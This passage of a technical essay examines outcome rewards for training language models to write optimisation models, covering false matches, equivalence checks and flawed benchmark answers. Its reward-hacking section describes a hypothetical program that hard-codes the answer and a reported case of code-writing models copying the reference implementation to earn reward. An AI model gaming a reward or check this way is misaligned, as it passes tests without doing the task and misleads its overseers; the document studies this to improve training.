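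Partial credit may have little long-run benefit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a right-or-wrong reward with one based on the share of tests a program passes. Partial credit sped up early learning, but models trained with the two rewards ended up at about the same level, and the sets of training tasks they solved differed by only 97 tasks.

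### What averaging can recover

But training doesn't depend on any single attempt. Suppose half the attempts at the golf-cart problem declare integer variables and half of those are correct, while every attempt with continuous variables is wrong. The average score is 0.5 with integer variables and 0 with continuous ones, so over many attempts training makes the integer declaration more likely. A choice that doesn't affect the score, such as calling a variable "x" or "golf_carts", is not reinforced on average. Morris and colleagues describe the same process, in which whatever correlates with the reward accumulates over repeated sampling and the rest cancels out.

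This is correct, and it explains how outcome training can work at all, but it takes many attempts. Suppose the naming choice also splits the attempts in half. In a group of eight with a 25% success rate, the average scores for the two names typically differ by about 0.31 through chance alone, not far below the real effect of 0.5. Over 512 attempts, the typical chance difference shrinks to 0.04.

The model easily gets those 512 attempts at a recurring habit such as declaring integers, but only eight per pass at a constraint peculiar to one problem. This fits the error counts for OMSO, and MIND's remaining errors shifted similarly. For MIND, wrong variable types fell from 11.8% to 7.1% of all errors, while missing or misused advanced techniques in constraints, such as those for logical conditions, rose from 1.0% to 11.7%.

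Large optimisation models pose a further difficulty, because an attempt scores only if everything in it is right. If an optimisation model has 30 components and the language model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole is right 0.9³⁰ = 4.2% of the time. Learning one component perfectly raises that to just 4.7%, and about 70% of groups of eight attempts still contain no success.

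### Choosing problems and adding attempts

A second reply is that uniform groups are useless but can mostly be avoided. If training uses only problems with success rates between 25% and 75%, at least 90% of groups of eight will be mixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to avoid uniform groups. RORL and SPEED-RL estimate success rates from sample attempts and concentrate on problems of middling difficulty. GRESO uses earlier rewards to predict which problems will give uniform groups, and skips them before generating any attempts. DAPO generates attempts at more problems than it needs and discards the uniform groups.

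Discarding groups that give no signal improves the update but doesn't recover the computation used to generate them. If 35% of groups give no signal, filling a batch takes 1/(1 − 0.35) ≈ 1.54 times as many problems. Zhang and colleagues reduce this waste with AERO, which makes eight attempts at each problem. If all eight fail, it adds two at a time until one succeeds or it reaches its limit. This raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt by 26%. AERO also drops surplus attempts before the update, leaving about 4.6 per problem instead of 16. Overall, it cut computation by about 48% and matched or slightly improved on GRPO's accuracy.

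When every attempt in a group still fails, AERO replaces the average score with an estimate that assumes one extra success and one extra failure. After eight failures the estimate is 1/10, so each attempt scores 0.1 below it and gets a negative advantage. The gradient is no longer zero, but it penalises all eight attempts equally and gives no information about what a better attempt would be.

More signal doesn't always improve results. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. On some prompts the model was confidently wrong and gave the same answer on every attempt, so GRPO had nothing to compare. They made the attempts more varied and trained for longer, which they estimate gave five to ten times as much effective gradient, but performance levelled off in the same place.

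Selecting middling problems also leaves out the hardest ones, where a modelling system has most to learn. The survey warns that overemphasising the most informative data may weaken learning on rare cases. A problem with a 2% success rate can become a middling one as the model improves on related problems, but one that needs a technique the model never tries will stay at zero, however often the filter rechecks it.

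MIND provides the best test of this in optimisation modelling. It applies reinforcement learning only to groups with between one and six correct attempts out of eight. When all eight fail, DeepSeek-V3 receives a failed attempt, with a correct solution as a guide, and rewrites only the parts that are wrong. The model being trained then learns to imitate the corrected attempt, which stays close to its own way of writing. The correction shows which part was wrong and what should replace it, which a right-or-wrong score does not.

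The baseline, DAPO, ignores failed groups but used the same 10,000 problems and the same reward as MIND. On OptMATH-Bench, where the base model had solved only 3% of the problems and failed groups should be most common, MIND solved 36.7% and DAPO 26.5%, a difference of 17 problems out of 166. On the other five test sets, the two were within 1.5 points of each other. However, MIND's corrections depend on a much larger model and on stored worked solutions, which outcome rewards are supposed to make unnecessary.

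## When a wrong model gives the right value

Comparing a model's objective value with the known answer can cause two kinds of error. A false positive is an optimisation model that doesn't describe the problem in the text (an unfaithful model) but whose value still matches the answer, so training reinforces it. A false negative is a faithful model whose value the scorer rejects, so training penalises it.

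*SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) gives an example that can produce a false negative. A company needs at least 100 units of material and can buy up to 60 at $4 each and up to 70 at $6 each. The cheapest plan is to buy 60 at $4 and 40 at $6, for a total of $480. A model that measures cost in cents gives the same purchases but a value of 48,000, so a scorer that checks for 480 gives it no reward. Every faithful model of a problem also gets no reward if the stored answer is wrong.

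### A small error that earns the reward

Suppose an attempt at the golf-cart problem correctly declares golf carts as integers but declares pull carts as continuous. With 17 golf carts, the 60% rule requires at least 11.33 pull carts, and moving 80 guests requires at least 80 − 68 = 12. The larger number happens to be whole, so the total is 29. The total is 32 with 16 golf carts and 30 with 18, so the solver returns 29 and the attempt earns the full reward.

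With 79 guests, the error changes the answer. The 17 golf carts leave 11 guests for the pull carts, but the 60% rule still requires 11.33 pull carts. A correct model has to use 12, so its answer remains 29. The faulty model uses 11.33 and returns 28.33, which fails at the training tolerance but would pass at the 5% tolerance used in OMSO's main evaluation.

The pattern repeats every 14 guests, because three golf carts and two pull carts carry 14 guests and meet the 60% rule exactly. For any 14 consecutive numbers of guests, the faulty model returns the right value for eight and a wrong one for six. The training problem uses only one number of guests.

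If two of eight attempts are correct and a third reaches the right value despite treating countable things as continuous, all three get an advantage of 1.29. Training on other problems partly offsets this, because the same mistake often gives a wrong value there.

### Why the value stays the same

A constraint is slack if a solution meets it with room to spare. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal describe a workshop that earns $50 on a desk and $30 on a bookshelf. Each item takes one machine hour, and the workshop has 100 machine hours and can sell at most 70 bookshelves. The best plan is to make 100 desks and no bookshelves, for $5,000. The limit on bookshelves is slack, and a model that omits it or sets it to 10 or 1,000 also returns $5,000. Checking only that value therefore can't distinguish these models from the correct one.

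In a convex problem, removing a slack constraint never changes the optimal value. Linear programs are convex, which means among other things that every point on the straight line between two feasible solutions is feasible too. Let z* be the optimum, and suppose that removing a slack constraint made a better solution z′ possible. Take a very small step from z* towards z′:

z = (1 − t)z* + tz′, with t small and positive.

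The point z meets all the remaining constraints because it lies between two points that do. It also meets the removed constraint, because z* satisfies it strictly and the step from z* to z is small. For a minimisation, convexity gives f(z) ≤ (1 − t)f(z*) + tf(z′), which is less than f(z*). So z would be feasible in the original problem and better than its optimum, which is impossible.

With integer variables, a small step may not be possible. In the golf-cart problem, the optimum is 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts, and the 60% rule is slack because 60% of 29 carts is 17.4. Removing the rule still lowers the answer from 29 to 20, because it allows a fleet of 20 golf carts. Integer variables can therefore expose a missing constraint that looked harmless. They can also hide errors, as the example with continuous pull carts shows.

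### Which errors a value can reveal

*OptArgus* sorts mistakes in modelling into 83 types, of which 18 concern the objective, 18 the variables, 31 the constraints and 16 the code. Some of them change the value on almost any data, such as optimising in the wrong direction or printing the wrong number as the objective. Most constraint errors, and variables of the wrong type, change it only if the data make the faulty part matter. A few mistakes, such as redundant variables, never change it, though they may slow the solver down.

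The golf carts provide examples of each:

| Error | Value with 80 guests | Value with 79 guests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 29 |
| Pull carts continuous | 29 | 28.33 |
| Golf carts continuous | 29 | 28.75 |
| Seats must equal guests exactly | 29 | 31 |
| 60% rule missing | 20 | 20 |
| Maximise instead of minimise | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Printed plan swaps the two kinds of cart | 29 | 29 |

The last error is of a type that *OptArgus* calls wrong solution variable readout. The program reports the correct total, but its plan uses 12 golf carts and 17 pull carts, which carry only 65 guests. The reported objective value would be correct whatever the number of guests, so a scorer would have to check the plan itself to find the error.

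### How often it happens

In *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general-purpose language model, 801 problems from six test sets. It returned the right result on 359, and they checked all of these outputs by hand for false positives. Four (1.1%) were unfaithful. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.8%.

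One of the four models omitted the requirement to use at least five large boxes, but an optimal plan used six. Another set one supplier's minimum order at 100 chairs instead of 10, which made no difference because the cheapest plan bought nothing from that supplier. A third had the wrong bandwidth for network links that the best route didn't use. The fourth reversed the signs for shortage and surplus in an inventory balance, so unmet demand wasn't penalised. It still gave the right value because the correct model also had a plan with no penalties.

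*OptArgus* reports much higher rates. Operations research experts reviewed 6,292 outputs that 13 language models produced for the same 484 problems. Of these, 4,788 matched the reference value, and the experts found errors in 580 of the matches, or 12.1%. The share varied by model, from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5, a large general model, to 31.1% for ORLM.

The two reviews differ in the language models and problems they cover, and probably also in strictness. Wrong variables were the most common fault in *OptArgus*, appearing in 1,126 outputs. Wu and colleagues were more lenient about at least some of these. Among the rejected outputs they reviewed, they left two cases undecided because the problem text didn't make clear whether people or pills had to be whole numbers. *OptArgus* also excluded stronger models such as GPT-5.4, which would have made too few mistakes on these problems to be worth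 studying. Its average is therefore weak evidence about the best current models, but the concern here is small trained systems.

SIRL, which Chen and colleagues trained with outcome rewards, matched the reference value on 90.3% of the problems, more than any other model in the panel. But 89 of its 437 matches contained errors, so it was fully correct on 71.9% of the problems and ranked seventh. Kimi-K2.5, a general model, matched on 88.6% and was fully correct on 85.1%. Anyone choosing between the two by objective value would pick SIRL, although it made errors on nearly twice as many problems.

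SIRL's remaining errors are consistent with the outcome reward being the cause, since 16.1% of its outputs had constraint errors and 14.5% had variable errors, but only 0.8% had objective errors. However, ORLM, which learnt by imitation, had an even larger share of wrong models among its matches. The panel also doesn't include SIRL's base model, so it can't show whether training created SIRL's errors or just failed to remove them.

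False negatives get less attention, although Wu and colleagues found more of them. They reviewed 339 of the 442 outputs the scorer had rejected. Nine couldn't be judged because the problem text was too ambiguous, and nine of the other 330 (2.7%) were faithful. One of these faithful outputs correctly represented a problem whose supplies and demands no plan could reconcile. The true share may be higher, because an automatic screening had judged the 103 unreviewed outputs more likely to be sound.

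### Testing on several sets of data

Two models that give the same value on one instance may give different values on others. Running each golf-cart program with 79 guests as well as 80 exposes three of the four errors that still gave the right value at 80. Testing with a random number of guests has a 6/14 (43%) chance of exposing the error of treating the number of pull carts as continuous. The chance rises to 1 − (8/14)³ = 81% with three random numbers of guests and 94% with five.

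The new data must make the error change the optimal value. Giving the workshop 200 machine hours instead of 100 would not reveal the missing limit on bookshelves, because desks would still be more profitable. Raising the profit on a bookshelf to $60 would reveal it, because the correct model's optimal plan would then be 70 bookshelves and 30 desks for $5,700, while the faulty model's would be 100 bookshelves for $6,000.

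Each new set of data also needs its own correct value, so somebody has to supply a reference program that can compute it, rather than a single stored answer. The attempts must accept new inputs too, but a modelling system often writes the numbers from the text straight into its code.

In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe two recent methods that use related tests. ReLoop changes a problem's parameters and observes how the program behaves, while the other method runs solver-based tests on transformed instances. They point out that a program can pass all such tests and still allow decisions that the formulation forbids.

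### Checking whether two models are equivalent

A stricter remedy compares the attempt's optimisation model with a reference formulation. Researchers often use an SMT solver for this, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a given set of logical and arithmetic conditions. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (2024) describes an early version of the idea, and Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's system, SOVER, works in three steps:

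1. A language model works out which variables and parameters in one formulation correspond to which in the other.
2. The SMT solver searches for a solution that is feasible in one formulation but not in the other.
3. If it finds none, it searches for two feasible solutions that the two objectives rank differently.

If both searches prove that no such case exists, the formulations have the same best solutions. In the example with a continuous pull-cart variable, the second step could return 17 golf carts and 12.5 pull carts, which shows where the models differ because only the faulty one allows that plan. The test also accepts a model that states costs in cents, because dollars and cents rank plans in the same order.

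Bhattacharyya and Baranwal tested SOVER on 2,178 pairs of formulations, each made up of an original and a version with a known change, such as new variable names, substituted variables or a missing slack constraint. They ran several other methods on the same pairs, including EquivaMap and a graph comparison. EquivaMap, from 2025, also uses a language model to match the variables, but then checks whether solutions stay feasible and optimal under that match. The graph comparison treats each formulation as a network of variables and constraints.

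| Method | Correct, all pairs | Slack constraint removed (243 pairs) | Variables substituted (243 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOVER | 99.8% | 241 | 243 |
| EquivaMap | 88.8% | 197 | 186 |
| Graph comparison | 62.9% | 243 | 51 |
| Gemini with step-by-step reasoning | 62.4% | 240 | 6 |
| Language model asked directly | 53.1% | 243 | 1 |

The bottom three methods score very well on missing constraints mainly because they reject most formulations that look different, including most of those with substituted variables. Used as training rewards, they would penalise a modelling system for unusual but correct formulations. EquivaMap has the same problem to a lesser extent. It rejected 189 of the 1,449 equivalent pairs (13%), usually because the language model had matched the variables badly. SOVER got only three of those pairs wrong.

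These pairs come from deliberate transformations of textbook-sized problems, and language models' own attempts are messier. Zhu and Xu (2026), in *ModelEquivBench*, compared optimisation models written by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 with reference models, and accepted a verdict only if a separate program could verify the proof. They aligned the variables in 571 pairs, but could determine whether the two models had the same feasible solutions in only 246. A graph comparison rejected 51 of the 233 pairs that they had proved to have the same feasible solutions.

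Zhu and Xu also provide evidence in favour of comparing values. None of the models that their proofs ruled out had been accepted for having a matching value. This evidence is weak, because they proved a difference in feasible solutions for only 13 pairs, and more than half the comparisons remained undecided.

An equivalence check would need a reference formulation for every training problem. Requiring one gives up much of the outcome reward's advantage over imitation, although some datasets, including ORLM's, contain formulations. Time is less of an obstacle. SOVER takes about seven seconds per pair, nearly all of it spent matching variables, so checking the 24,000 attempts in one pass of OMSO's training would take about 47 hours on one machine and much less on several. Larger models are harder to check because the SMT solver's work can grow exponentially when there are thousands of integer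 variables and constraints. *FLARE* (2026) uses theorem proving with language models instead.

Comparing an attempt's written formulation with its own code needs no reference, but it checks only whether the two agree, not whether they model the problem correctly. If both leave out the 60% rule, for example, the comparison won't reveal the omission. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for 3,034 problems with language models of six sizes, and repaired the mismatches. The share of outputs whose formulation and code agreed rose from 43.2% to 88.2%, but only 40.2% both agreed and had the correct answer.

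### Accidental matches and reward hacking

The four false positives that Wu and colleagues found look like accidents, in which the language model made an ordinary mistake and the data happened to hide it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking, by contrast, as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of solving the intended task. Training makes reward hacking more common because it increases the reward.

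In optimisation modelling, a language model could find by trial and error in its reasoning that the golf course needs 29 carts, then write a program that minimises n subject to n ≥ 29. The solver would return "optimal" and 29, and OMSO's reward would give the program full marks even though it leaves out the guests, the golf carts and the 60% rule. This trick is practical only for problems small enough to solve without a solver, but many training problems are that small.

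There seems to be no documented case of such a trick in a trained modelling system. Guan and colleagues' results for OMSO are some evidence against it there. Their graders judged the code's objective correct for 81.4% of problems before training and 87.8% afterwards, and that share would probably have fallen if programs with invented objectives had become more common.

*Kevin* (2025) describes clear cases in a neighbouring field, the training of language models to write fast code for graphics processors. Smaller models often copied the reference implementation they were supposed to replace, or used error handling to fall back on it when their own code failed. These copies were probably the only attempts in their groups to earn a reward, so dividing by the standard deviation gave them an especially large advantage. A stronger base model made the problem less common but didn't end it, and the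 developers had to add a rule that gave zero reward to any attempt using the reference library's functions.

A language model can also learn to write wrong optimisation models without any deliberate trick. Suppose one kind of constraint can be left out of 90% of training problems without changing the optimal value, and attempts that include it have a fatal coding error 20% of the time. If everything else is right, leaving the constraint out earns the reward 90% of the time, and including it earns the reward 80% of the time. Training would then teach the language model to leave it out. Each match with the known answer would look like an accident, and only a comparison of many outputs from before and after training could reveal the habit.

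Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, raise a similar concern about mathematics and programming, where rewarding the final answer can reinforce flawed reasoning that happens to reach it. They trained one model to write the reasoning and used a second, fixed model to turn that reasoning into an answer. Half the reward depended on the answer. The other half was a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning improved the second model's success rate. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9% on programming and from 64.7% to 69.2% on mathematics. The gains suggest that the answer-only reward had missed useful improvements in the reasoning, but they don't measure how often it had rewarded bad reasoning.

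## Where known answers come from and how many are wrong

Optimisation modelling has no supply of known answers comparable to the keys that examiners write for every school mathematics exam. *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also has no large natural source of examples, such as the code that programmers share on GitHub or the questions they answer on Stack Overflow.

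### Why answers are scarce

To produce a known answer, someone has to write a problem with complete data, formulate it correctly and solve it. Formulating it is the slow part. Yang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *ORThought* (2025) that in logistics the rules can change faster than experts can reformulate the model. Their test set, LogiOR, includes a formulation, working Gurobi code and a solver-checked value for every problem, but has only 92 problems.

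Companies formulate such problems all the time, but their data are often confidential. Many real problems also have no agreed answer until somebody decides what matters most. ORLM's and SIRL's training problems descend from 686 cases, one of which concerns a restaurant that allocates seats in two periods. Its goals are satisfied customers, high revenue and efficient service. The worked solution gives satisfaction and revenue a weight of 1 each per seat and leaves efficiency out. The restaurant can fill at most 60 seats in the first period and 70 in the second, so the stored answer is 2 × (60 + 70) = 260. A manager who gave satisfaction a weight of 2 would get 390.

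The public test sets are small. IndustryOR has 100 problems, and NL4OPT has 245, down from 289 after researchers removed low-quality ones. Training sets are larger only because language models wrote most of the problems. OMSO used 3,000 problems from ORLM. Chen and colleagues had about 70,000 problems left after filtering and trained SIRL on a random 10,000 of them.

### Starting from a problem or from a model

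OR-Instruct, the method used to generate ORLM's data, starts from existing problems. According to Xiao and colleagues, a language model changes a problem's constraints or objective, rewrites its scenario, or adds a modelling technique. For example, it might turn the golf-cart problem into one about buses and minibuses with a limited number of drivers. A language model then writes the new formulations, and human experts remove poor ones. Mistakes are more likely on harder problems, so the answers are less reliable for the problems from which a modelling system has most to learn.

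OptMATH works in the opposite direction. A program generates an optimisation model, a solver solves it, and a language model describes it in words. The answer is correct for that model, but the description may be incomplete. One OptMATH problem gives the cost of assigning an aircraft to each of two routes, followed by "and so on". If a language model described the golf-cart LP file but omitted the 60% rule, the stored answer would be 29, while the correct answer to the problem as written would be 20.

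### Making answers by vote

Chen and colleagues also start from existing problems, but they choose the answer by a vote among a language model's own outputs:

1. A language model combines a seed problem with one of 100 industry scenarios to write a new problem, then makes it harder.
2. A language model checks that the result is realistic and consistent.
3. The model attempts the problem under ten prompts, each of which assigns it a different expert role.
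4. If the code crashes, the model rewrites it. If the solver reports that the problem is infeasible, the model rewrites the formulation too.
5. A program records each response's objective value. From the LP file it also reads whether the response maximises or minimises, how many binary variables it has and how many other integer variables.
6. The response that agrees most with the others supplies the stored answer.

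The score of response r is

S(r) = √n_value + √n_direction + √n_binary + √n_integer,

where each n is the number of responses, including r itself, that share that feature with r. The formula allows a weight on each term, but Chen and colleagues set all four to 1. Because of the square roots, a second supporter adds more (0.41) than a tenth (0.16).

Suppose all ten responses to the golf-cart problem minimise and none uses binary variables. Each then gets √10 twice.

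| Responses | Value | Integer variables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with continuous variables | 28.57 | 0 | √4 + 2√10 + √4 = 10.32 |
| Three correct | 29 | 2 | √3 + 2√10 + √6 = 10.51 |
| Two without the 60% rule | 20 | 2 | √2 + 2√10 + √6 = 10.19 |
| One with the ratio misread | 38 | 2 | √1 + 2√10 + √6 = 9.77 |

A plain vote on the value would store 28.57, but the richer vote stores 29 because six responses require a whole number of carts, even though their totals differ.

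However, constraints don't affect the score. If six of ten responses leave out the 60% rule and the other four are correct, the only scored difference between them is the value. The six score 11.94 and the four score 11.49, so the incorrect value, 20, becomes the known answer.

Chen and colleagues tested both votes on five test sets. A 7-billion-parameter model was right on 37.6% of problems with one response, 42.2% with a plain vote among five responses and 45.0% with the richer vote among five. With ten responses, the plain vote reached 44.4% and the richer vote 46.3%. The paper reports a gain of 30.5% with five responses. This figure averages relative gains, and most of it comes from OptMATH-Bench, where accuracy rose from 5.7% to 13.0%. On NL4OPT and EasyLP, the richer vote added less than one percentage point.

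Even the better vote was often wrong on hard problems. A 32-billion-parameter model with ten roles and the richer vote matched the reference answer on 39.3% of ComplexLP problems and 36% of IndustryOR problems. Faulty reference answers account for some of these failures, but probably not most.

Two details of the procedure could let errors through. The ten roles are very similar, and the first five all describe a Python engineer and optimisation specialist who knows Gurobi, so a misreading that comes naturally to the language model can recur across roles and win the vote. The procedure also has infeasible models rewritten, and if the problem really has no solution, the language model may keep rewriting until it drops a constraint.

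The final filter may also concentrate errors. Chen and colleagues remove easy problems by discarding those on which a 32-billion-parameter model matches the stored answer in at least eight of ten attempts. These are also the problems whose answers have the most support. If 10% of the answers are wrong, and the filter removes half of the correctly labelled problems but none of the wrongly labelled ones, the share of wrong answers rises to 10/(45 + 10), or 18%.

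For such a dataset, a "known" answer is one that a language model gave often enough. Training on the dataset can still help a weaker model, but the reward measures agreement with another model's usual answers, including the wrong ones. This is close to imitation, although the weaker model copies only the answers.

Filtering existing datasets doesn't remove this dependence. In *OR-PRM*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had LLMOPT write a formulation and code for each problem. They kept the problem only if the code ran, a small language model confirmed that the solution met the stated constraints, and GPT-4o judged that the formulation matched the text. Only the GPT-4o check compares the formulation with the original problem. The filter may also remove sound problems that are too hard for LLMOPT.

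### What experts found when they checked

Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts look for errors in public test sets, with at least three experts confirming each one. They report errors in at least 54% of the problems in IndustryOR, 26.4% in NL4OPT, 23.7% in ComplexLP, 16% in the 605-problem OptiBench and 8.1% in EasyLP. The errors include contradictory or unbounded problems, poorly defined parameters and wrong answers.

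Zhang and colleagues had a team of operations research faculty and doctoral students review three test sets four times over a month. They concluded that about half of the problems in IndustryOR and ComplexLP, and 41% of those in OptMATH-Bench, needed correction or clarification. The table shows the main types of fault. Some problems have more than one, and the total includes rarer types.

| Fault | IndustryOR | ComplexLP | OptMATH-Bench |
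|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong stored answer | 25% | 20% | 6% |
| Missing data | 0% | 7% | 29% |
| Unclear whether quantities are whole numbers | 4% | 20% | 0% |
| Otherwise ambiguous | 11% | 1% | 7% |
| Any fault | 50% | 51% | 41% |

OptMATH-Bench has few wrong answers but many incomplete problem descriptions, as one would expect when each description is written from an existing optimisation model. Lu and colleagues may have increased the share of incomplete descriptions by selecting problems that their own system had failed to solve, since a system is bound to fail when the description omits necessary data.

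Some of the incorrect answers are easy to prove wrong. In one OptMATH problem, eight cities exchange medical supplies, and the stored minimum cost is 6. Sending two units from city 6 to city 3 costs 1 per unit, and sending one unit from city 2 to city 0 costs 2. These shipments meet every city's needs at a total cost of 4. A problem in IndustryOR had a stored value of 472.3 although it had no feasible solution.

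GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scored 40–60% on the original test sets and 70–90% on the corrected ones, using the same method of answering. Fixing wrong answers accounts for only part of this rise, because the team also added missing data and clarifying sentences, and accepted more than one answer when a problem had several valid readings. To fill gaps in the data, they often used numbers that OpenAI's reasoning models had invented while solving the problem, then checked the result by hand.

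According to the *OR-PRM* abstract, over 30% of annotations in mainstream datasets are severely flawed. The introduction gives the same figure for final answers in IndustryOR. The paper's examples of faults also include broken code and datasets written for different solvers. These faults can make an example unsuitable for imitation, but they affect an outcome reward only if they changed the stored answer.

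### Why the audits disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the experts counted as an error. On ComplexLP, the survey's lower limit for the error rate is 24%, while OptiMind's figure is 51%. OptiMind's figure falls to about 30% without the problems whose only fault is that they leave unclear whether quantities must be whole numbers. On IndustryOR, only half of the problems that needed attention had a wrong answer. The others might have had a usable answer but unclear wording.

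Experts can also read the same text differently. In a problem from IndustryOR, a company earns £30 on each unit of product A and £10 on each unit of B. A unit of A takes six hours and a unit of B takes three, with 40 hours available, and the company must make at least three times as much B as A. The text adds that A takes up four times as much storage space as B, and that at most four units of A can be stored. This could mean that A and B share a space big enough for four units of A, or that the limit applies only to A. Solving each version gives four possible answers:

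| | Fractions allowed | Whole units only |
|---|---|---|
| A and B share the space | £146.67 | £140 |
| The limit applies only to A | £160 | £150 |

Zhang and colleagues correct the stored answer from 146.67 to 160. They present the problem as an example of confusion between whole and fractional units, but a profit of £160 requires 2⅔ units of A, so the new answer also allows fractions. The answer changed because they read the sentence about storage differently. Either reading is defensible, but a modelling system that didn't choose theirs would score 0.

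### Scores on corrected test sets

Several teams have published their own corrected versions of these test sets, and Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on them. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved at the first attempt. GPT-5 was a frontier model in 2025, though newer models have since overtaken it. The other two are smaller trained systems: OptiMind has 20 billion parameters, and this version of SIRL has 32 billion.

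| Test set | Corrected by the team behind | GPT-5 | OptiMind | SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | OptiMind | 82.7 | 72.0 | 49.3 |
| IndustryOR | SIRL | 69.7 | 61.3 | 29.3 |
| IndustryOR | LogiOR | 68.3 | 69.7 | 38.9 |
| IndustryOR | The 2025 survey | 66.7 | 68.0 | 47.9 |
| ComplexLP | OptiMind | 87.9 | 85.4 | 63.8 |
| ComplexLP | SIRL | 72.6 | 72.9 | 53.1 |
| ComplexLP | The 2025 survey | 65.8 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

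GPT-5's score on ComplexLP varies by 22 points depending on who corrected the benchmark. SIRL beats GPT-5 by 17 points on the survey's version but loses by almost 20 on the version from SIRL's own team. The versions don't contain exactly the same problems, since Xiao and colleagues removed faulty ones while others repaired them, but that seems unlikely to explain the reversal.

Differences in convention probably explain more of it. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models short hints about common mistakes in each type of problem. One hint was that goods may pass through intermediate places unless the text forbids it. With these hints, GPT-5's score on the survey's ComplexLP rose from 65.8% to 85.6%, and SIRL's fell from 83.1% to 77.0%. GPT-5 probably improved because the hints showed which reading of the problems the stored answers were based on, since a few sentences of advice are unlikely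 to have made it so much better at mathematics.

GPT-5 also solved 81.8% of the linear problems in the corrected OptMATH-Bench at the first attempt, and 89.9% when it could revise its code four times after seeing the solver's output. On LogiOR, the corresponding figures were 59.8% and 66.3%.

### When a wrong answer teaches the error

A wrong stored answer has one of two effects in training, depending on whether any attempt returns it. Suppose that out of eight attempts at the golf-cart problem, two are correct, three leave out the 60% rule and return 20, and three crash. The advantages under GRPO are:

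| Stored answer | Correct attempts | Attempts without the 60% rule | Crashed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 (right) | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 31 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 (wrong) | −0.77 | 1.29 | −0.77 |

If the stored answer is 31, perhaps because of a typing error, every attempt fails and the problem is merely wasted. If the stored answer is 20, training rewards attempts that omit the rule and penalises correct attempts as much as those that crash. A wrong answer chosen by vote is more likely to do this kind of damage, because it is one that language models tend to give.

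Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, measure the damage by the distance between the advantages under the right and wrong answers:

d = √(Σ (A_i − Ã_i)²),

where A_i is attempt i's advantage under the right answer and Ã_i its advantage under the wrong one. In the example, d is 2.83 for a stored answer of 31 and 4.81 for 20. Wang and colleagues prove that a larger d lowers the limit on how closely the update can follow the correct direction. In the simplest case, where the attempts pull the model's parameters equally hard in unrelated directions, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is 1 − d²/(2G) for a group of G attempts. For the stored answer of 20, this is 1 − 23.2/16 = −0.45, so the update points partly the wrong way. With 31 there is no update from the answer at all.

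If hundreds of stored answers treat countable things as continuous, they push the model towards doing the same, whereas scattered errors partly cancel out over a long training run.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that bad training data can seriously harm a model's accuracy. The team trained GPT-OSS-20B to imitate solutions and measured its average accuracy on their corrected test sets. The model scored 68.2% before this training, 57.9% after training on the original data, and 81.7% after training on cleaned data. The stored answers can't account for the whole difference, because the cleaned data also had clearer problem texts and better-written solutions. To test the answers more directly, the team kept the original problems and answers but replaced the solutions with new ones that reached those answers. The model trained on this data also scored lower than the one trained on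 the fully cleaned data.

These results come from imitation, and reinforcement learning may tolerate errors better. When Zhang and colleagues relabelled 2,700 OR-Instruct problems, 602 answers (22%) changed. At that rate, about 670 of OMSO's 3,000 problems would have had wrong answers, yet OMSO's accuracy still rose. Many of those wrong answers may have been harmless because no attempt ever returned them.

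The new answers also came from a vote. GPT-OSS-120B solved each problem 64 times using hints written by experts, and the most common value became the answer. More attempts reduce the effect of random slips but make a mistake shared by most attempts more likely to win. If each attempt has a 40% chance of the right value and a 60% chance of the same wrong one, the right value wins about 27% of votes among ten attempts and about 5% among 64, with ties split evenly. The hints matter because they can change what most attempts do. Experts wrote them after examining 10 to 20 disagreements between the model and the stored answers for each type of problem. This method can't find errors on which the model and the stored answer agree.

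### Buying answers only where they matter

Another way to use scarce expert time is to request correct answers for only some problems. Wang and colleagues tested this on mathematics and logic problems with a method called CARE. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the most common answer serves as a pseudo-label. CARE then sorts the problems into three groups:

- A small classifier estimates whether the pseudo-label is right, using the spread of answers, the length of the attempts and the model's internal activations. Training uses the most reliable pseudo-labels, with less weight on those the classifier is less sure of.
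- For the remaining problems, a second classifier predicts d, the distance between the right and wrong advantages. CARE buys the correct answer where the predicted distance is largest, for up to 20% of all problems.
- Training skips the rest.

The method also uses the bought answers to train the two classifiers. Wang and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives on six mathematics tests. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

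| Source of answers in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% correct answers at random, pseudo-labels for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with 20% correct answers | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems hardly helped, because wrong pseudo-labels on the rest still harmed training. Training only on the labelled problems worked better than adding the pseudo-labelled ones. In a separate experiment, accuracy stayed stable when the wrong pseudo-labels were left out, but rose and then collapsed when all of them were used. As the model got worse, so did its pseudo-labels, which made it worse still. Stored answers can't cause this spiral because they don't change during training, but leaving out the doubtful ones could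 still help.

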